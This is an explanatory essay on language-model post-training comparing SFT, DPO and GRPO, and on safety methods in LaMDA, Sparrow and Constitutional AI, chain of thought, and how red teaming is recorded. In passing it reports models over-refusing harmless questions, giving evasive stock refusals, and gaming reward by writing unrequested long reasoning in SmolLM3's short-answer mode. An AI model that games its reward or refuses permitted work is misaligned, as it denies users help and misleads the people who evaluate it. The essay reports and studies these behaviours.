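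A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets $A = 1.73$ and the others $-0.58$, and training makes responses with a positive $A$ more likely. If all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt, so GRPO can only reinforce responses the model already produces sometimes.

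*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) contains an unusually direct comparison. The task was to turn descriptions of multi-step decision problems into mathematical models. All six versions began as the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Further training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 |
| DPO only | 18.9 |
| GRPO only | 23.5 |
| SFT only | 34.1 |
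| SFT, then DPO | 40.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 58.3 |

SFT was the best single method, as in Zephyr's ablation. After SFT, GRPO added 24 points and DPO only 6.

GRPO's advantage over ordinary DPO may come from its training data rather than its reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO trains on responses that the current model has just written, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed set. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from October 2025, describes an experiment by Meta researchers that separates the two effects. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 47.4 on a maths test. Ordinary DPO raised this to 53.7 and GRPO to 58.1. A version of DPO that collected new responses from the model throughout training reached 58.7, and refreshing them only every 100 steps worked just as well. In this experiment, the advantage came from fresh responses, which DPO could use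 as well as GRPO could.

Hugging Face's later 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3, followed the Zephyr pattern of SFT and then preference training, using a variant of DPO called APO. For responses with written-out reasoning, the team used no judge. It treated responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred and those from a 0.6-billion-parameter one as rejected. In early tests, APO improved on SFT by 15 to 20 percentage points on IFEval, a benchmark of following precise instructions. This is better evidence for preference data than Zephyr's ablation because IFEval doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgments, though the training data did target instruction following.

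The team skipped reinforcement learning for SmolLM3, mostly for lack of time, and returned to it after the release. The model has one mode for short answers and another for long reasoning. When the team applied GRPO to the short mode, the model raised its reward by writing long reasoning in that mode too. With a length penalty, GRPO nearly doubled APO's score on a 2025 maths competition, but training both modes together remained unstable.

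GRPO does not always outperform other methods. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters would rely on information in the prompt. DPO helped most, SFT moderately and GRPO only a little. The GRPO result applies to models that rarely gave the context-based answer before training, so each group of samples contained little to reinforce.

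### Can better supervised data do the same job?

LIMA argued in 2023 for small, carefully chosen SFT data sets, but it included no preference training for comparison. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) included it and found that a better mixture of SFT data beat the mixtures behind Tülu and Hugging Face's SmolTalk, both before and after DPO was applied to all three. Better data therefore helped with or without preference training, but this doesn't show that preference training is unnecessary.

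*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) found that, for models that handle images as well as text, training on preferred and rejected answers worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the same number of examples. The title calls this reinforcement learning, although the main comparison doesn't use a reward model.

Comparing methods on equal numbers of examples also matters to anyone paying for annotation. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed number of examples, up to 15,000, between SFT and either DPO or GRPO. They tried five splits, from all SFT to none, on maths, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness. For most tasks, the splits that came within 10% of the best result spanned 55% to 75% of the possible range.

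This is reassuring for a developer who has to pick a split, but it doesn't mean the methods are interchangeable, because a 10% tolerance is generous. Zephyr's MT-Bench score after SFT alone was about 5% below its score after DPO, so by this standard DPO's entire benefit would count as negligible.

Supervised data could match RLHF on a benchmark as early as 2023. WizardLM-70B, which had only SFT on model-written data, scored 7.71 on MT-Bench, well above the 6.86 of Llama2-Chat, which was trained with RLHF. But much of the data that open developers used, including Zephyr's dialogues, came from OpenAI models that had been through RLHF themselves. Imitation can pass on the results of reinforcement learning cheaply, but only from a model that has already been trained with it.

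DeepSeek's R1 project, from January 2025, went furthest in the other direction by training R1-Zero with GRPO directly on a base model, with no SFT. Hugging Face still recommends starting with SFT, and says DeepSeek was an exception because it had no stronger model to copy. DeepSeek used R1-Zero mainly to seed the full R1, which alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists methods that instead add the SFT and reinforcement learning losses together in a single stage.

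Lambert and Timbers (2026) say in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that large-scale reinforcement learning became the central part of training with R1. Timbers adds in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes at the same time. Those recipes still use preferences as one reward among several, but Lambert notes that reward models fitted to human choices are no longer the main target.

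Many of the 2026 recipes then return to supervision at the end. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how, for DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain with SFT and GRPO. A single student model then wrote its own responses and learned to match the relevant specialist's probabilities token by token. This method, called on-policy distillation, can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen3 team reported that reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a 2024 maths competition from 55.0 to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4 in 1,800. The 1,800 hours exclude the compute used for the teacher, and Qwen's flagship models had been through two stages of reinforcement learning.

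## Safety rules, chain of thought and red teaming

Most of the preference experiments so far measured how helpful or capable a model became. Safety adds a difficulty because someone has to define harm before anyone can write a safe example or pick the safer of two responses. Google, DeepMind and Anthropic all wrote rules for this in 2022 but used them in very different ways.

### Who applies the rules

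Google had people apply its safety rules for LaMDA. Thoppilan and colleagues listed things the model should never say, covering risks of harm, unjust treatment of groups, and misinformation. The list is broad enough to rule out financial advice and taking sides on a political candidate. Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with the model, some of them deliberately provocative, and other crowdworkers checked each response against the list. A response counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of three raters saw no violation. Google then fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these labels as well as to write replies, using the labels but not the text of the rules. The model drafts several candidate replies to each message, and the system discards those with a low predicted safety and sends the best of the rest.

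DeepMind kept its rules separate. Sparrow's 23 rules are short and make sense on their own, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and a few concern helpfulness, such as staying on topic. Glaese and colleagues gave each rater one rule, asked them to get Sparrow to break it, and then asked whether it had. These judgments trained a rule reward model, which takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed it. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a response was

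$$R = R_{\text{preference}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule } i} - \text{penalties}$$

where $n$ is the number of rules, and the penalties discourage long or malformed responses. (DeepMind rescaled the preference and rule scores so that neither would swamp the other.)

The best version of Sparrow also used the reward models after training, to choose among eight candidate responses. This reranking step uses a geometric mean over the rules instead of an average, so a single clear violation lowers the score more. If a response has a 0.99 chance of following each of 22 rules but a 0.01 chance of following a 23rd, the average is 0.95 and the geometric mean is 0.81.

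DeepMind had good evidence for judging rules one at a time. When two raters checked the same conversations, their agreement was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for a general rule against harm, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that received the individual rules also detected violations better than a general one, even with half the training data. The general rule was still useful because at least 19 of 566 conversations that probed it contained harms that no specific rule covered.

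Anthropic had a language model apply the rules. The method in *Constitutional AI* has a supervised stage (steps 1 to 3) and a reinforcement learning stage (steps 4 and 5), each with 16 written principles:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that someone wrote to elicit a harmful response.
2. The same model criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. It does this four times.
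3. Anthropic fine-tunes a base model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and another model chooses between them according to a random principle.
5. These choices, known as AI feedback, train a reward model together with people's choices about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

People therefore don't label any data for harmlessness, though Anthropic still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Using more principles did not improve the rewritten answers' harmlessness scores. Many of Anthropic's principles are similar to one another and refer to harm in general, whereas Sparrow's rules directed raters to problems they would otherwise have overlooked, so this finding and DeepMind's results don't necessarily conflict.

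### Is supervised fine-tuning enough?

Comparing Sparrow with LaMDA can't settle the post's second open question, whether adding RLHF makes a chatbot safer than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. Besides the differences already described, LaMDA filters its replies for safety before sending them, so its results don't show the effect of SFT alone. The tests also differ, because Google ran LaMDA on fixed prompts from earlier adversarial conversations, while DeepMind's raters probed Sparrow live, one rule at a time.

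Comparisons within a single paper are more useful. Glaese and colleagues tested a prompted base model, a version with SFT, and versions with reinforcement learning. (In their overview, they describe reinforcement learning as starting from the prompted model, but in their detailed account, the final Sparrow starts from the SFT model.) SFT and reinforcement learning both reduced rule-breaking. Reinforcement learning with reranking did best, and raters got that version of Sparrow to break the target rule in only 8% of conversations.

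It is harder to tell how much of this came from reinforcement learning, because the paper gives the SFT model's violation rate only in a chart. It does give numbers for how often answers with evidence were plausible and supported, which was 57% for SFT, 76% for SFT with reranking, and 78% for reinforcement learning with reranking. The last two are within error of each other, so most of the improvement on this measure came from reranking.

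Anthropic's supervised model was more harmful and less helpful than the company's earlier type of RLHF model, which was trained on human choices about both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the two models were trained on different data, so it is cleaner to compare the supervised model before and after the reinforcement learning stage, which made it significantly more harmless. That stage also added nearly a million prompts, so some of the gain may come from more data.

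Reinforcement learning can also make a model less safe. Sparrow broke more rules when DeepMind rewarded it only for responses people preferred, and Anthropic's helpful-only model became more harmful as RLHF went on. The reward has to cover safety, and even then it can miss problems such as stereotyping. On ambiguous questions designed to expose stereotypes, where "I don't know" was the correct answer, Sparrow was right 65% of the time, compared with 87% for the prompted model. Sparrow's wrong answers tended to follow the stereotype.

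More recently, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, fine-tuned models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used STAR-1, a set of safe reasoning examples generated with DeepSeek-R1. On a safety benchmark scored from 0 to 1, this raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model derived from R1 by 0.39, but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score than the R1-derived model but ended with a lower one. The researchers suggest that the examples suited models related to the one that wrote them. Two other SFT data sets helped little or did harm.

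Reinforcement learning on STAR-1, with a reward for safe reasoning and answers, improved the R1-derived model's safety and slightly improved its maths. Across model families, reinforcement learning improved safety more, and more consistently, than SFT did. But one of the two safety benchmarks only counts refusals, so a model could score well by refusing too often.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that making refusals about 5% of the SFT examples is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. So a small share of refusals in the SFT data is probably enough to make a chatbot decline most plainly harmful requests. Reinforcement learning with safety in the reward seems to improve on that, especially when people are trying to make the model fail.

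### Chain of thought and evasive responses

Suppose someone buys three tickets at £12 each and pays with a £50 note. A model using chain of thought (CoT) would first write that the tickets cost £36 and that 50 minus 36 is 14, and then answer £14. Each step becomes part of the text that the model is continuing, so later steps can build on it. Developers can prompt for this with "let's think step by step", or fine-tune a model on examples that include the steps. (The post traces the prompt to the paper that introduced CoT prompting, but *Constitutional AI* credits it to a different paper, by Kojima and colleagues.)

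On safety, Hugging Face makes the stronger claim that CoT fine-tuning "sometimes" does better than RLHF on harmlessness without making the model evasive. An evasive model answers sensitive questions with stock refusals, such as "I can't answer that". The post cites *Constitutional AI* as evidence, including sample responses in an appendix.

The paper doesn't show this. Its explicit CoT came mainly from the model that compared pairs of responses, which reasoned about which response in each pair was less harmful before choosing one. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant on those choices, not on the reasoning. The appendix samples also compare two models that were both trained with reinforcement learning.

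The assistant beat the RLHF models on harmlessness even when the labelling model chose without reasoning, so CoT was not the main reason for the improvement. Adding CoT made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. CoT also made the labels overconfident, because the reasoning usually ended up committing to one option. Anthropic had to limit the label probabilities to between 40% and 60% to stop the assistant from learning extreme responses.

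The RLHF model was more evasive because crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier project had favoured evasive responses to harmful prompts, and the model learned to give them. It could get stuck refusing for the rest of a conversation. For the new tests, Anthropic told raters to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. This is a sensible standard for a useful chatbot, but Anthropic's researchers think it probably lowered the harmlessness scores of the RLHF model, which had been trained on the old preferences. The new assistant also had faults when overtrained, such as telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most harmful prompts.

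A more charitable reading is that the post meant the supervised stage, in which the model criticises its answer before rewriting it. The critique is a form of written reasoning, and the rewritten answers were rarely evasive. But Anthropic fine-tuned on the rewritten answers without the critiques, and for large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to how harmless the rewrites were. The fine-tuned model was more harmless only than the RLHF model trained purely for helpfulness, so on this reading "sometimes doing better than RLHF" is literally true, but only for that comparison.

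Later work does train models on reasoning about safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes one such method, deliberative alignment, in which a strong reasoning model receives written safety policies and produces reasoning and a response for each prompt. Developers remove the policies, filter the results with a reward model, and fine-tune another model on what is left. That model learns to recall the relevant rules and reason about them without being given them. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards, so the method usually complements reinforcement learning rather than replacing it. The STAR-1 experiment tests the post's claim more directly by comparing SFT on safety reasoning with reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning did better.

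Written reasoning can make a model less safe. Jia and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without it, on prompts about deception. The model's safety score was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it. What the model reasons about seems to matter a great deal. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports that models followed written specifications better, without further training, when they reasoned about the behavioural rules, reasoned about the safety rules, and then revised the whole answer. Leaving out any of these three steps made the results worse.

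The post was right that chain of thought would become important for safety, but its evidence came from a different use of the technique. Its third takeaway, that chain-of-thought fine-tuning makes models less evasive, had little support at the time.

### Recording the effects of red teaming

The term "red teaming" comes from military planning and cybersecurity, and *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes how the practice spread through industry, regulation and public debate as a way of evaluating models. Developers also use red-teaming attempts as training data. This makes the post's last question, about recording and reproducing the effects, harder to answer, because an attempt is no longer a fair test of a model that has trained on it.

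Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) with data from 38,961 red-team attempts and a detailed account of its instructions, procedures and statistical methods, in the hope of developing shared standards. Google told the people who tested LaMDA that it would not release their conversations. That may have been fair to them, but it means outsiders can't repeat the work.

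Sharing data made its flaws visible too. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the preference data from Anthropic's earlier assistant, which developers had used to train more than 200 models. They read about 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful of two:

| Type of response | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: a reasoned refusal or a helpful explanation | 11.8 |
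| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or a failure to understand | 44.5 |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7 |

Anthropic had deliberately left harm undefined to encourage variety, so the data includes both prompts about violent crime and one asking what the model would write in alphabet soup, with no label for severity. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. In the audit's experiments, training on the full data set led models to refuse harmless questions, unevenly across demographic groups. A useful record therefore has to include what the testers were told to look for and how serious each failure was, as well as the conversations.

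To measure the effect of red teaming, developers also need to train one model with its data and one without, and run both on the same test. DeepMind did roughly this with Sparrow. Adding red-team conversations to reinforcement learning lowered the violation rate, as did adding the rule reward, and using both lowered it most. The overall violation rate of 8% would have hidden the lack of improvement on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults, but DeepMind also broke the results down by rule.

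That test relied on paid raters, which makes it expensive to repeat. Anthropic made a cheaper test by training a model to predict how its red-teamers had rated their own success on a scale from 0 to 4. It then used the model to score each version of its assistant on 64 prompts kept out of training, averaging over 256 responses to each prompt. Outsiders with the prompts and the scoring model could repeat a test like this, though it would only cover the kinds of failure that those prompts bring out.

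Methods for recording red teaming exist, but developers have not applied them consistently. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) identifies gaps in what organisations disclose and warns that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". It proposes a question bank for developers to use when they plan and report an exercise.

### What H4 did about safety

H4 did little about safety in its first year, despite having "harmless" in its name. Tunstall and colleagues say their work on Zephyr did not consider whether the model produced harmful outputs or gave illegal advice. They left this to future work, saying that suitable synthetic data would be harder to curate. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, Lambert wrote of the team that "we still prioritize capabilities over safety". The team added warnings about harmful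 text to the interfaces of its beta models, but he doubted that this was enough.

The same essay explains why H4 shared less data than it wanted to. The team bought human feedback from commercial vendors and intended to publish it, but legal discussions and contract terms delayed several releases and stopped others. Lambert compares this to buying a sandwich from a shop that then decides whether you may eat it. H4 also had little control over the labellers' pay and conditions, so it asked for workers in the United States, at a higher price, to limit the damage.

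Hugging Face made a more serious attempt at safety four months after Zephyr with *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), which reproduces Anthropic's method with open models. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model answered about 42,600 of Anthropic's red-team prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them. H4 used half of the results as SFT data and the other half as preference pairs for DPO, with the rewritten answer preferred to the original. H4 took only the prompts from Anthropic's data and generated new responses, so it avoided the poor responses that the audit later found, but not the irrelevant prompts.

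On ten harmful prompts kept out of training, the model trained with SFT alone and the one trained with SFT and DPO both avoided undesirable content every time. A baseline trained with SFT and DPO but no constitutional data avoided it on only five. The safety data mattered more than the choice of method here, but ten prompts are too few to show whether DPO adds anything to SFT, especially since both models got perfect scores. Adding some of the new data did not make the SFT model less helpful, as its MT-Bench score rose from about 6.25 to 6.38, probably because the Mistral model that wrote the data was a strong chatbot.

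H4 published the code and the data this time, and others have used them. *contextual constitutional ai*, a post on LessWrong, used 6,000 of H4's red-team prompts to test a variant of the method. The documentation is weaker. The model card for Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI* says only "More information needed" under intended uses, limitations and training data.
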